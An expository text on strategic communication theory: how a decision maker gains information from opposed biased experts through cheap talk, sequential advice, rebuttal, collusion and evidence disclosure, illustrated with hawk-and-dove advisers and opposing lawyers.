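If the dove says "four" to get the four battalions she wants, the hawk can say "six". That is two more than her number, so the minister believes him and sends six, exactly what he wants. The dove ends up two battalions above her wish, when honesty would have left her one above it. If she shades by only half a battalion and says "four and a half", the hawk has to say "six and a half" to be believed. He does, because that is closer to six than four and a half is, and she is worse off again. Overstating doesn't help her either, since the force only gets larger. So the dove tells the truth, and the minister learns the exact number even though both advisers want to mislead her.

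The method stops working at the top of the scale. If the dove says "ten and a half", the hawk would need to claim twelve and a half to pass the test, and the minister would never send that many, because no situation could call for it. For any need between ten and twelve, the dove therefore says only that it is in that range, and the minister sends eleven. She learns the state exactly if it is below 1 − 2b, and otherwise learns only that it is above that point.

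The interval formula, applied to this equilibrium, gives the minister's loss. The one uninformative range is 2b long, so

loss = (2b)³/12 = 2b³/3.

For b = 1/12 that is 0.0004. The table compares it with the losses from a single expert, for this and other biases.

| Second speaker's bias b | In battalions, out of 12 | Loss with that expert alone | Loss if that expert decides | Loss with an opposed first speaker | Needs the minister learns exactly |
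|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 1 | 0.0278 | 0.0069 | 0.0004 | below 10 |
| 1/5 | 2.4 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0053 | below 7.2 |
| 1/4 | 3 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0104 | below 6 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 0.0833 | 0.1111 | 0.0247 | below 4 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | none |

The dove's bias does not appear in the formula. The equilibrium would be the same whether she wanted one battalion too few or eleven. The method requires only that she dislike a larger force than the right one, because the penalty for shading is always a larger force. The hawk's bias matters because it sets how far above her number he must go to be believed.

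Krishna and Morgan use this equilibrium to prove their main result on opposed experts. A lone hawk's last boundary always lies below 1 − 2b, so the pair tells the minister everything the hawk would have told her alone and more. This holds for any hawk with a bias below 1/2, including those between 1/4 and 1/2 who alone would tell her nothing. The hawk also benefits when the dove speaks. At b = 1/12, his expected loss falls from 0.035 to about 0.007.

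The uninformative range is also half as long as under the open rule in the 1989 committee model, so the loss is one eighth as large.

The minister's reasoning is also easier to accept than the House's response to simultaneous reports of seven and six, which Krehbiel found implausible. When the dove says "six" and the hawk then says "seven", the minister sends six, because a hawk would say "seven" whether or not six was right. If the hawk says "eight", she believes him, because a hawk who knew that six was right would not want her to send eight.

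Still, this is the most informative of many equilibria, including babbling, and people might never reach it. When Minozzi and Woon (2019) had people play a game of this kind in the laboratory, a second opinion did not improve decisions, regardless of the directions of the two biases.

### Extremists and the order of speaking

Krishna and Morgan call an expert an *extremist* if, in every state, he prefers the most extreme action the decision maker could ever justify to the right one. For a hawk, that action is sending all twelve battalions. If the border needs none, a hawk with bias b wants 12b battalions, and he prefers twelve to none only if 12b is at least six. With these penalties, then, an expert with a bias of 1/2 or more is an extremist, and one with a smaller bias is a *moderate*.

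The minister learns nothing from two extremists on opposite sides, in any equilibrium where a greater need never leads to a smaller force. Krishna and Morgan call this the *crossfire effect*, after *Crossfire*, an American television programme that set a committed right-winger against a committed left-winger.

If an extremist dove speaks first and an extremist hawk second, the minister can't learn the exact number over any stretch of the scale. If the minister did, the right number would have to be the largest force the hawk could obtain after each of the dove's statements, because he would take any larger one. But then the dove could name a slightly smaller number. The hawk couldn't raise the force above it, so he would accept it, and she would gain.

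That leaves coarse reports, in which the minister learns only which interval the state is in. The dove can use the same trick at the boundaries. If she strictly preferred the higher of the two neighbouring actions at a boundary, the boundary would move. If she strictly preferred the lower, she would ask for it just above the boundary and get it. So she has to be exactly indifferent between the two actions at the boundary, as she would be if she were advising alone. A lone expert with a bias of 1/4 or more can't sustain even one such boundary, so only babbling is left.

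The second speaker is useful only if there is an answer he would give if the first had lied but not if the first had been honest. An extremist has no such answer because he wants the largest force he can get in either case, so his objection is no evidence of whether the dove was telling the truth.

Until its last step, the argument relies only on the second speaker being extreme, so the order matters whenever just one of the two is extreme. Krishna and Morgan's example pairs a dove with a bias of 1/2 and a hawk with a bias of 1/3, who wants four battalions too many. Neither would reveal anything if consulted alone. If the dove speaks first, the minister learns the exact need when it is below four battalions and sends eight otherwise, with a loss of 0.025. If the hawk speaks first, the minister learns nothing, and her loss is 0.083.

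The order matters even more when the moderate is milder. If the same extremist dove is paired with a hawk whose bias is one battalion, the minister's loss is 0.0004 when the hawk speaks last. When the dove speaks last, every boundary has to leave the hawk indifferent, as it would if he were the only adviser, so the minister learns only what he would have told her alone and her loss is 0.028.

When both experts are moderates, the loss from the revealing equilibrium depends on the second speaker's bias, so the less biased expert should go last. If a hawk wants three battalions too many and a dove one too few, the minister's loss is 0.0104 with the hawk last and 0.0004 with the dove last. With the dove last, the method is mirrored and fails at the bottom of the scale instead of the top, so the minister learns every number above two battalions.

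Li's *Advice from Multiple Experts* compares three ways of consulting two experts, using an example where each expert's bias is private. Simultaneous advice transmits the most information, followed by speaking in turn, and then by an arrangement in which the second expert can only block or pass on the first one's message, though two experts still do better than one.

Extremists are useless partly because the minister cannot commit herself in advance. To keep an extremist hawk honest, she would have to threaten to send at least twelve battalions more than the dove's number, and nobody would believe her. If she could commit to doing so, and had the troops, the self-serving test would work at any bias. In *Decision Rules for Experts with Opposing Interests*, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk study decision makers who consult two experts under a fixed decision rule, with no payments. They prove that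 the rule can use the same action to punish every pair of recommendations that should not occur.

### The right of reply

The 2001 published version of *A Model of Expertise* adds a round in which the first expert can answer the second. Krishna and Morgan show that with opposed experts this rebuttal can give full revelation, provided the sizes of the two biases add up to no more than 1/2, or six battalions out of twelve.

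We can build such an equilibrium from the one above. Let the dove speak, then the hawk, then the dove again, each with a bias of one battalion. For needs of up to ten battalions, nothing changes, and the minister ignores the dove's second statement. Above ten, the hawk had no believable way to object in the earlier equilibrium. Now he can object by naming any higher number, and the dove must respond. If she concedes, the minister sends the hawk's number. If she stands firm, the minister sends the smaller of her original number and the hawk's number minus two.

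Suppose the border needs 11.5 battalions, and the dove, who wants 10.5, says it needs 10.5. The hawk objects and says 11.5. The dove can concede and get 11.5, or stand firm and get 9.5. Both are one battalion from what she wants, so she may as well concede, and her understatement has gained her nothing.

Now suppose the border does need ten and a half, and the dove has said so. If the hawk objects with "eleven and a half", the dove wants nine and a half, which is what she gets by standing firm. The hawk would end up with one battalion fewer than if he had kept quiet, so he doesn't object.

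The rebuttal works because the dove's choice between the two forces depends on the state. The hawk's objection alone could not distinguish an honest dove from a dishonest one at the top of the scale, but when the dove must concede or stand firm, her own interest leads her to reveal which she is.

The limit on the biases also follows from this construction. The dove needs a smaller force to fall back on, and it has to be below the hawk's number by twice her own bias. That must be possible everywhere above 1 minus twice the hawk's bias, where he can't object unaided. So twice her bias can be at most 1 minus twice his, which means the two biases can sum to at most 1/2. If they are equal, each can be at most 1/4, which is also the limit for full revelation when the two experts report at the same time.

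A right of reply helps little when the experts are only slightly biased, because they have little left to reveal. It reduces the loss from 0.0004 to zero when each expert is biased by one battalion, and from 0.0104 to zero when each is biased by three. Like the self-serving test, it depends on experts telling the truth even when lying would serve them equally well.

### Two decisions at once

Both the uninformative range and the extremists exist because the scale has an end. Krishna and Morgan remarked that if the right number could be arbitrarily large, the hawk could always name a figure high enough to pass the test, and the minister would always learn the true state. In *Strategic Communication Games*, Miura (2012) asked whether this still holds when the experts advise on two things together, and found that in general it does not.

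The difficulty is that experts who are opposed on one question may agree on another. In Miura's example of a tax on alcohol, experts who disagree about the total can't compromise if they discuss only the total. If they advise on whisky and wine separately, they can agree on a lower wine tax and a higher whisky tax than would be best for society.

The minister could face the same problem if she also had to decide on aircraft. Suppose the border needs five battalions and three squadrons. The hawk wants six battalions and the dove wants four, but both want three and a half squadrons. Each expert's dissatisfaction is the straight-line distance from the decision to the combination he or she wants, with a squadron counting the same as a battalion. The right decision is 1.12 away from what each of them wants.

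The dove speaks first and says that the border needs 5.1 battalions and three squadrons, a slight exaggeration in the direction she likes least. The hawk replies with 4.98 battalions and three and a half squadrons. If the dove's statement were true, he would want 6.1 battalions and three and a half squadrons, and his proposal would be just as far from that as hers. By the self-serving test he has nothing to gain, so the minister believes him and sends almost the right number of battalions and half a squadron too many. This leaves the hawk 1.02 from what he wants and the dove 0.98, so both have gained and the minister is worse off.

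Miura shows that the original test is safe only when the two biases point in exactly opposite directions, so that no change pleases both. He fixes it by having the minister also reject the hawk's correction if it moves the decision from the dove's statement in a direction the dove would welcome. In the example, adding half a squadron is such a move, so the minister disregards the hawk and keeps to the dove's figures. The dove then gains nothing by exaggerating.

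With this stricter test, the minister can learn everything about both decisions whenever the experts have opposing biases, which Miura defines as biases at a right angle or wider when drawn as arrows from the right decision. If the angle is narrower, full revelation is impossible whatever the minister believes, because the first expert can gain by shading the truth in the direction the second favours, and the second will always endorse the change. *Sequential cheap talks* (Kawai, 2015) also gives a necessary and sufficient condition for full revelation when two experts speak in turn on several issues. Miura describes an earlier version of that work as extending the positive result beyond squared losses.

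If at least two members of a larger panel are opposed in this sense, the minister can listen to those two and ignore everyone else. Krishna and Morgan expected something similar on a single bounded scale, where the least biased expert would still determine how much the minister learns, as long as he doesn't speak first.

Miura's positive result, like the one-issue version it extends, assumes that neither decision has a limit. Forces and taxes do have limits, and near them the experts again have too little room to object.

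## What the results depend on: exact knowledge, known biases and no collusion

In the committee models and in the game where advisers speak in turn, the hawk and the dove know exactly how many battalions the border needs. The minister knows exactly how biased each of them is, and the two advisers never agree beforehand on what to say. None of these conditions holds fully with real advisers. When a condition fails, some of the results still hold, some need a different procedure, and some no longer hold.

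### Advisers who make mistakes

Suppose the hawk and the dove each get the number right 99 times out of 100. The other time, the adviser mistakes a number drawn at random from the scale for the right one. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini 1999) uses errors of this kind to test whether full revelation still occurs when experts report at the same time.

If advisers never made mistakes, honest ones would never disagree, so the House could answer reports of "seven" and "six" by sending five. Once mistakes happen, honest advisers will sometimes disagree. Either the border needs seven and the dove is mistaken, or it needs six and the hawk is. Both are equally likely, so the House should send about six and a half. But compromising this way rewards lying, because when the border needs six, the hawk can say "eight" and get almost exactly the seven he wants.

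Even if the mistakes happen only once in a million reports, the House still has to choose the midpoint when the reports conflict. Battaglini proved that on a single scale, no equilibrium in which both experts report the true number survives these errors, whatever the biases and however long the scale. If both biases are large enough, no fully revealing equilibrium of any form survives. The 1989 committee equilibrium, as Gilligan and Krehbiel wrote it, has the same weakness. With these errors, reports of "three" and "two" would mean that the border needs two or three, so the House would no longer respond by sending six.

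Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, found a way around this when the scale is long compared with the biases. Each expert reports a different piece of the answer, so the two reports can't conflict.

Suppose the scale runs to thirty battalions instead of twelve and each bias is still one battalion. The minister divides the scale into a hundred cells of 0.3 battalions each, numbered 00 to 99. She asks the hawk for the second digit of the cell that contains the border's true need. She asks the dove to add the cell's two digits and give the last digit of the sum. If the border needs 14.2 battalions, the cell is 47. The hawk says "7" and the dove says "1", since four and seven make eleven, and only cell 47 fits both answers.

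If the hawk says "6" instead, the two answers give cell 56, and the minister sends 2.7 battalions more. The hawk wanted only one more, so he does better by telling the truth. Any lie by the hawk changes the force by at least 2.7 battalions, and any lie by the dove changes it by at least three. The minister ends up within 0.15 battalions of the right number unless the hawk or the dove makes a mistake, in which case she sends the wrong force. She never has to interpret a contradiction, because every pair of digits names a cell.

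With ten digits, the scheme needs a scale more than 25 times as long as the bias. Four digits allow the shortest scale, which still has to be more than sixteen times as long as the bias. The scale in our border example is too short, with twelve battalions and a bias of one. On a scale of 120 battalions, each expert could use 57 symbols, and the cells would be less than 0.04 battalions wide. Ambrus and Lu present the scheme as something a decision maker could propose to her experts, since the digits don't correspond to anything that advisers would naturally talk about.

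A more realistic kind of error, in which each expert's estimate is always slightly off, makes this harder. The two estimates never quite agree, so an expert whose estimate falls near the edge of a cell can't tell which cell the other has in mind. He may shade his answer to avoid the penalty for a mismatch, the other expert then adjusts to that, and the scheme can break down. Ambrus and Lu solve this with an impartial mediator who hears both estimates privately. If no state could have produced both, he passes on random figures instead, drawn from a distribution so spread out that the expected penalty for lying is infinite. That only works if the scale has no end. On a long but finite scale, a second round of talk can work for some kinds of error. One expert first announces a set of cells, chosen so that a single cell covers every estimate the other could have. Ambrus and Lu do not know how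 much one round of direct talk can achieve in general.

Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, kept only equilibria that remain equilibria under a broad range of beliefs about the experts' errors. These resemble the equilibria with one expert. The experts report intervals and never reveal everything, however long the scale is. The decision maker still benefits from choosing experts with small, opposite biases.

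Glynia (2022), a doctoral thesis, adapts the self-serving test to experts who speak in turn and have noisy information, and finds that full revelation is impossible. Partial revelation requires that the experts lean in opposite directions and that everyone knows how the noise works.

### Advisers who know only a little

In Austen-Smith's *Interested Experts and Policy Advice* (1993), each expert has only a little evidence. *On the bright side of correlation information transmission* (Battaggion and Karakoç, 2022) uses a version in which each expert privately sees a signal, either "large" or "small", and the chance of "large" equals the state. If the border needs nine of the twelve battalions, each adviser has a three-in-four chance of seeing "large".

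A minister with one honest adviser sends four battalions if he reports "small" and eight if he reports "large". A hawk who saw "small" can add four battalions by lying, but this benefits him only if his bias is more than half of that, or two battalions. With two honest advisers, she sends three, six or nine battalions, depending on how many report "large". Each adviser now moves the force by only three battalions, so lying benefits him if his bias is more than one and a half.

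The second adviser thus makes the first harder to trust, whichever way each of them leans. If both biases are below one and a half battalions, the minister's loss falls from 0.056 with one adviser to 0.042 with two. If they are between one and a half and two, she can have one honest adviser but not two.

A dove adds so little here because honest advisers often disagree, so the minister can't treat a mismatch between their reports as a sign of lying. She therefore loses the check that made opposed experts useful. According to Valsecchi's summary of Austen-Smith's results, it matters little whether the experts' biases are alike or opposed, and experts reveal more when they report one after another than when they report at the same time.

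The limit tightens further if the two advisers share sources. If they look at the same sign half of the time, each can add only 2.4 battalions by lying, and they stop reporting honestly at a bias of 1.2.

### Actions the minister can justify

The punishments for lying also need room on the scale, because the minister can only take actions that some state of the border would justify. When opposed experts with equal biases report at the same time, full revelation is possible only if each bias is at most a quarter of the scale. Battaglini showed that unequal biases must add up to no more than half the scale.

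*Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) extends the condition to decisions about several things at once. For every pair of conflicting reports, there must be an available action that neither expert would prefer to the right one if that expert were lying. If the biases can be any size, there must be one action that is as bad as possible for both experts.

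In their example, a policymaker divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants too much for education and a right-wing analyst wants too much for the military. Neither is biased about healthcare. If their claims conflict, she can give the whole budget to healthcare. That leaves nothing for either analyst's cause, so by Ambrus and Takahashi's condition she can learn the truth however biased they are. If she had only education and the military to fund, every pound taken from one would go to the other, so she could not hurt both analysts. As with the hawk and the dove, large biases would then stop her from learning the truth.

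The healthcare response is flawed because it requires the policymaker to believe that neither education nor the military deserves anything, even when the two claims differ by only a pound. Ambrus and Takahashi therefore looked for equilibria in which nearly identical reports lead to nearly identical actions. When the possible decisions fill a two-dimensional region with a smooth edge, no fully revealing equilibrium meets this requirement, even if the biases are tiny, unless they point in exactly the same direction. Under mild conditions, the experts can still convey some information however large their biases are, as long as the biases are not exactly opposite.

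Battaglini's best-known result applies when neither decision has a limit. Suppose a general wants one battalion too many, an air marshal wants one squadron too many, and each is unbiased about the other's forces. The minister asks the general only about squadrons and the air marshal only about battalions. Neither gains by lying. Any two answers make up a complete plan, so they cannot contradict each other, and a rare mistake does little harm. Battaglini (2002), the published version of the same paper, shows that this works for almost any pair of biases, however large, if the minister asks each expert the question on which that expert agrees with her. It fails when the biases lie along a single line, as they do when a hawk and a dove disagree only about the number of battalions.

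### Biases the minister does not know

The self-serving test depends on the minister's estimate of the hawk's bias. If the dove says "five" and the minister thinks the hawk's bias is one, she believes the hawk when he says "seven" or more. Suppose his bias is really 1.1, so that when the border needs five battalions he wants 6.1. Seven is closer to 6.1 than five is, so he says "seven" even though the dove is honest, and he gets two battalions too many.

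Overestimating the hawk's bias does much less harm than underestimating it. If the minister thinks his bias is 1.1 and it is really 1, she believes him only when his number is at least 2.2 above the dove's. The dove can then report a number up to a tenth of a battalion too low before the hawk finds it worthwhile to object. A minister who isn't sure how biased the hawk is should therefore assume the largest bias she thinks plausible.

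The House loses nothing by taking that precaution when the two advisers report at the same time. It can put the largest plausible bias into its rule for conflicting reports, and neither adviser gains by lying as long as that figure is no more than a quarter of the scale. *Revelation in multisender cheap talk* (2019) shows more generally that, when the range of actions is limited, full revelation can survive uncertainty about the biases whenever it is possible at all.

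Uncertainty about the experts' biases does more harm when the experts also know only part of the truth. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases* (Karakoç 2022), each expert may be moderate or extreme, and only that expert knows which. If the decision maker worries enough about extremists, she can do better with one expert than with two.

The model with the "large" and "small" signs suggests why. Suppose each adviser has an even chance of being an extreme hawk who always says "large". The minister then discounts that word, so a moderate hawk who says it falsely gains less but also overshoots less. A lone moderate now stays honest only up to a bias of one and a third battalions, instead of two. With two such advisers, the limit drops to about one and a quarter. A moderate whose bias falls between those figures is therefore honest when consulted alone but not when the minister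 also consults a second adviser. The gap is narrow in this example, and both possible extremists lean the same way. In Li's example, which also has private biases, two experts did better than one.

*Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024) studies whether a decision maker can simply ask experts how biased they are, before they learn the state. A lone expert never gives an honest answer that she can use. She could reward the more biased type for admitting his bias by offering him a finer set of intervals, but the less biased type would start claiming the larger bias before the reward was large enough to persuade the more biased one.

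Competition for the job can lead experts to reveal their biases truthfully. Suppose a minister will hire one of two candidates, each with a bias of either 2 or 2.4 battalions. If they claim the same bias, she picks one at random and listens to him. If they claim different biases, she hires the one who claimed the smaller and ignores his advice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that both types then tell the truth about their bias, provided the chance that a candidate has the larger bias is between 0.61 and 0.81. A candidate with the larger bias expects his rival to have it too, so if he claims the smaller one, the minister will probably hire him and ignore his advice.

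If that chance is 0.7, the candidates differ 42 per cent of the time, and the minister then acts without advice. Her loss is 0.069, which is higher than the 0.057 she would incur by hiring one at random and never asking about bias.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also give an example meant to show that asking is worthwhile if she can commit to a lottery over whom to hire when the claims differ. The example doesn't establish this gain, because its comparison assumes that an expert she hadn't questioned could convey at most two intervals. By their formula, that holds only if the more biased type has a probability above 0.118, and the example uses probabilities between 0.068 and 0.092.

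*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Horner and Onuchic, 2026) considers audiences that hear competing sources and don't know which one is reliable. People who start out better informed are more likely to work out whom to believe, so hearing both sides may widen the gap between them and the badly informed.

### The equilibrium that people play

Even when all the earlier assumptions hold, the hawk and the dove may reveal very little, because the game has equilibria besides the 2001 and 1989 committee equilibria. In one, the minister listens only to the hawk, and in another she listens to neither adviser. She can ignore one adviser for the same reason she can ignore both.

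The best argument for expecting a good equilibrium is that, before the facts are known, both advisers want it as much as the minister does, as a lone expert would. If she explained beforehand how she would read their reports, her plan would suit all three of them.

But the explanation would have to cover how she will respond to conflicting reports. These never occur in a fully revealing equilibrium, so the advisers couldn't learn her response from experience and would have to take her word for it. Vaccari (2021) found in *Competition in Costly Talk* that restricting the decision-maker's beliefs to sensible ones can remove full revelation even when lying is costly. The digit scheme is better in this respect because the minister eventually uses every pair of answers, though the advisers still have to learn the code.

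### Advisers who agree on a story

*Collusion* means that the experts agree on their reports before they give them. As we saw with the rule of following the lower report, two hawks can easily agree to add one battalion each to their reports, and neither then wants to back out. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021) shows that experts with identical preferences can do well even without a secret agreement. If they can choose what to find out, there is an equilibrium in which both investigate exactly what suits them best and report it honestly. Their reports are credible because the decision maker can check one against the other, but she learns only what they chose to learn.

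Suppose the border needs five battalions, so the hawk wants six and the dove wants four. If both name the same number, the minister sends that many. Each one's penalty is the squared difference between the number sent and the number they wanted.

| Number both report | Hawk's penalty | Dove's penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 (the truth) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
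| 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Even if they could pay each other, they would have nothing to gain from a false number, because the truth gives the smallest total.

If the experts can pay each other, the minister still gets the right number only when their biases are equal and opposite. Suppose the right number is five battalions, the hawk wants eight and the dove wants four, and each expert's penalty is the squared distance from the number they want. Reporting six instead of five cuts his penalty from nine to four and raises hers from one to four. He gains five and she loses three, so a payment worth four from him to her would leave both better off. The minister would get one battalion too many, half the difference between the two biases.

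The experts can also trade without money if they advise on more than one decision. Suppose two borders each need five battalions, and each expert's bias is again one battalion. The hawk cares four times as much about the northern border as about the southern, and the dove has the opposite priorities. If they tell the truth, each has a total penalty of 5. If they agree to say 5.6 for the north and 4.4 for the south, each has a penalty of 3.2. The minister follows their matching advice and sends 0.6 battalions too many to the north and 0.6 too few to the south.

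The dove would be tempted to cheat on this deal. If she reports 5 for the north when the hawk reports 5.6, the rule for conflicting reports gives 3.6, which is close to the 4 she wants. So the deal needs the advisers to trust each other or expect to make more deals, as advisers who meet every week may well do.

Battaglini's test for collusion accounts for this temptation. He calls an equilibrium collusion-proof if the experts, taking the decision maker's responses as fixed, have no other equilibrium between themselves that is better for one and no worse for the other. The two hawks' equilibrium fails the test. The general and air marshal's equilibrium passes, although both could gain from a binding agreement. If the border needs five battalions and three squadrons, both would prefer five and a half battalions and three and a half squadrons. But once the air marshal has inflated the number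 of battalions, the general does best by giving the true number of squadrons.

Letting advisers confer can also help the decision maker. Martimort and Semenov (2008), in *The Informational Effects of Competition and Collusion in Legislative Politics*, study interest groups that tell a legislature what they want. Members of a strong coalition share information credibly, which makes it easier to communicate their joint interests. Valsecchi describes a model by Wolinsky in which many experts share one bias and the decision maker sorts them into groups. Members talk only within their group, and each group makes one report. The decision maker then learns more than the experts would like.

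### An unbiased adviser

If an unbiased adviser knew the state exactly, the minister could ask him and ignore the rest. The choice is harder when the adviser knows only part of it. *Sequential Communication* (Evans and Reiche, 2013) models a decision maker with three possible decisions and two experts, one biased and one unbiased. She always does best when they speak publicly, one after the other, and the best order depends on how likely each expert thinks a conflict of interest is, given that one is possible.

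Sometimes she should let the unbiased expert speak first to silence him. She may also be better off if the biased expert knows everything the unbiased one knows, and she may prefer to replace the unbiased expert with a second biased one. The unbiased expert's information can therefore matter less to her than its effect on what the other expert is willing to say. We saw a similar effect when the dove's presence made the hawk less reliable.

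The order also matters for readers of online advice, because they can stop at any time. *Sequential Cheap Talk Consultation and the Optimal Ordering of Experts* (Le Quement, Rivas and Kawamura, 2025) studies a platform that arranges biased and unbiased sources for a reader when each message takes effort to read. The best arrangement for the reader is partly random and doesn't always put the more reliable sources first.

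## When experts can show evidence

So far, neither the hawk nor the dove could prove how many battalions the border needed, so what the minister learned depended on how she would respond to conflicting claims. But many experts can support their claims with evidence. A general can produce a satellite photograph, and a lawyer can produce a contract. Economists model such *evidence* as something an expert can withhold but not forge.

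Consulting opposed experts works more directly when they can show evidence, because each discloses what the other would hide and the decision maker doesn't have to work out whom to believe. In cheap talk, where experts can't prove their claims, a second expert helps only if the prospect of contradiction changes what the first is willing to say.

### Two lawyers and a surveyor's report

A homeowner sues a builder over a damaged wall. The judge wants to award exactly what the damage cost, and every figure from nothing to £12,000 is equally likely beforehand. The owner's lawyer wants the largest possible award, and the builder's lawyer wants the smallest. Both have a surveyor's report that gives the exact figure, and each may show it to the judge or say nothing.

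If the lawyers could only make claims, they would be two extremists on opposite sides, and the judge could expect to learn nothing. When they can show her the report, she learns the figure even if she is naive. Suppose she awards £6,000 if neither lawyer shows it. If the damage is £9,000, the owner's lawyer shows the report, and if it is £2,000, the builder's lawyer does. If she awarded £1,000 by default instead, the owner's lawyer would show any higher figure and the builder's lawyer any lower one. She learns the figure whatever the default award, because whenever the default is wrong, one of the lawyers prefers the right award and can prove it.

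Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, give the same proof for a decision maker with only two options. If two opposed experts can both prove the state, she chooses correctly in every equilibrium. No babbling equilibrium exists, because she cannot ignore proof.

The size of the biases doesn't matter either, as long as they are opposed. Unlike with cheap talk, they can exceed a quarter of the scale. If the hawk and the dove both hold a photograph that shows the right number of battalions, the hawk produces it whenever silence would lead to too few, and the dove whenever silence would lead to too many.

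### When rivalry replaces a sceptical judge

The judge may not need the second lawyer. Suppose only the owner's lawyer appears, and he certainly has the report. If the judge awards £6,000 when the lawyer stays silent, the lawyer will show the report only when its figure is higher. A judge who realises this will take silence to mean that the damage is below £6,000, and award £3,000. The lawyer will then show any figure above £3,000, so silence will imply damage below £3,000, and the same reasoning pushes the award for silence down to zero. In equilibrium the lawyer shows every report, because the judge assumes the worst when he doesn't.

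*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines when a decision maker also needs the parties to compete. If she thinks strategically and knows the parties' preferences and which facts to ask about, competition may be unnecessary. If she is naive or badly informed, competition is not enough in general. For example, if two shops compete to sell a customer a heater, neither will mention a fault that both heaters have.

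Milgrom and Roberts found two cases in which competition can make up for the decision maker's lack of knowledge and sophistication. In one, the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, like those of opposing lawyers. In the other, the decision maker wants what is best for the parties, so a bad decision gives at least one of them a reason to speak up. In other cases, she needs both competition and scepticism.

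Scepticism works less well when a lawyer may be silent because he has no report. Suppose each lawyer has the report only three times in four, independently of the other, and cannot prove that he or she lacks it. If the owner's lawyer appears alone, he shows only figures above £4,000, and the judge awards £4,000 if the lawyer shows nothing. Half the time that he shows nothing, he has no report and the expected damage is £6,000, and the rest of the time he is hiding a report and the expected damage is £2,000. The judge's award of £4,000 is the average of these two amounts.

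The table gives the judge's loss in this example, with £12,000 counted as 1. Without any evidence it would be 0.0833.

| Who appears | Judge always awards £6,000 after silence | Judge allows for what silence means |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's lawyer alone | 0.0521 | 0.0370 |
| Two lawyers for the owner | 0.0443 | 0.0133 |
| One lawyer on each side | 0.0208 | 0.0208 |

The naive judge does best with opposed lawyers. The loss with them is the same in both columns because each lawyer is equally likely to be hiding something, so she is right to infer nothing from silence.

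The sceptical judge does better with two lawyers on the same side than with two on opposite sides. Each will show any figure above £2,400, and both lack the report only one time in sixteen. When the lawyers are opposed, only one wants her to see any given figure, and if that one doesn't have the report, the other keeps quiet.

The opposed lawyers also show less than they would alone. The owner's lawyer now hides everything below £6,000 instead of £4,000. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, prove that this happens whenever opposed experts may hold the same evidence and pay nothing to show it. Some decision makers, they add, would therefore be better off with one expert. The judge here would not be, because the lawyers are equally likely to have the report. A judge who cared mainly about claims just above £4,000 could be better off with only the owner's lawyer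 if the builder's lawyer rarely had the report.

The ranking changes when the experts are only mildly biased. Suppose the hawk and the dove are each biased by one battalion, and each has the photograph three times in four. A lone hawk hides it only when silence would bring up to two battalions more than the border needs, and the minister's loss is 0.0224. De-biasing him completely lowers the loss only to 0.0208, because he still lacks the photograph a quarter of the time. Adding a second hawk instead lowers the loss to 0.0094, and adding a dove lowers it to 0.0058. Most of the gain comes from having a second person who might hold the photograph. The dove is better than another hawk because she will show it when the hawk would hide it.

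### Paying someone to look

Somebody has to find the evidence first, and searching takes effort that the court can't observe. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) compares employing one neutral investigator with employing two who each work for one side. The argument for two relies on rewards that depend on the decision.

In a made-up example, searching for evidence for either party takes £1,000 worth of effort and succeeds with probability 0.4. If the court gets evidence for only one party, it rules for that party. If it gets evidence for both or neither, it keeps to a compromise.

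A neutral investigator earns a bonus when the court departs from the compromise, since that is the only sign that he found anything. If he plans one search, he earns the bonus with probability 0.4. If he plans both, the probability is only 0.48, because two successes cancel out and leave the court at the compromise. The second search adds just 0.08, so the bonus must be at least £12,500 to justify the £1,000 of effort it takes. With that bonus, he expects to earn £6,000 for £2,000 of work on both searches. If each search succeeded at least half of the time, no bonus would persuade him to do both.

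Two advocates each earn a bonus only when the court rules for their own side. Searching raises an advocate's chance of the bonus from zero to 0.24, which is the 0.4 chance of finding evidence multiplied by the 0.6 chance that the other side finds nothing. A bonus of about £4,170 is enough to make the search worthwhile. Each advocate then earns an average of £1,000, so the court pays an average total of £2,000, a third of what it pays the neutral investigator.

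*Partisan Advocates* finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones even when the court can base their pay on the information they provide, such as documents, as well as on the decision.

An advocate who finds evidence for the other side will hide it, which is a real drawback, but a neutral investigator is also tempted to hide evidence. If he finds evidence for both parties, he can earn his bonus by hiding either piece, and nobody else is looking for it. With two advocates, the other may find what the first one hid, but only if she searches in the same places.

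Che and Kartik (2008), in *Opinions as Incentives*, study a single adviser who wants the same thing as the decision maker but starts with a different opinion about the facts. The further apart their opinions, the harder the adviser works to gather information, but the less of it the adviser shares. The decision maker still does best to choose an adviser who disagrees with her at least a little. Disagreement about facts is not the same as bias, but the result suggests that de-biasing an expert can reduce the expert's effort to gather information. Cheap-talk models leave out this effect because in them the expert already knows the state.

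Courts try to uncover hidden evidence through cross-examination, in which one side tries to persuade the judge that the other has withheld something. Fluet, in *Adversarial disclosure with cross examination*, finds that without safeguards this makes rulings worse. It reduces errors in favour of the party being questioned but increases errors in favour of the questioner, who also has less reason to gather evidence because questioning can substitute for it.

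### Choosing which tests to run

Sometimes neither party knows the facts, and each chooses what to investigate. Suppose the judge thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the builder caused the damage, and she rules for the owner if the odds are at least even. The owner's lawyer can choose a test that favors his client, like the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's earlier work on a single persuader. He orders one that always implicates a guilty builder but also implicates an innocent one half the time. When the test implicates the builder, the odds that he is guilty are exactly even, so the owner wins two cases in three, although the builder is guilty in only one in three.

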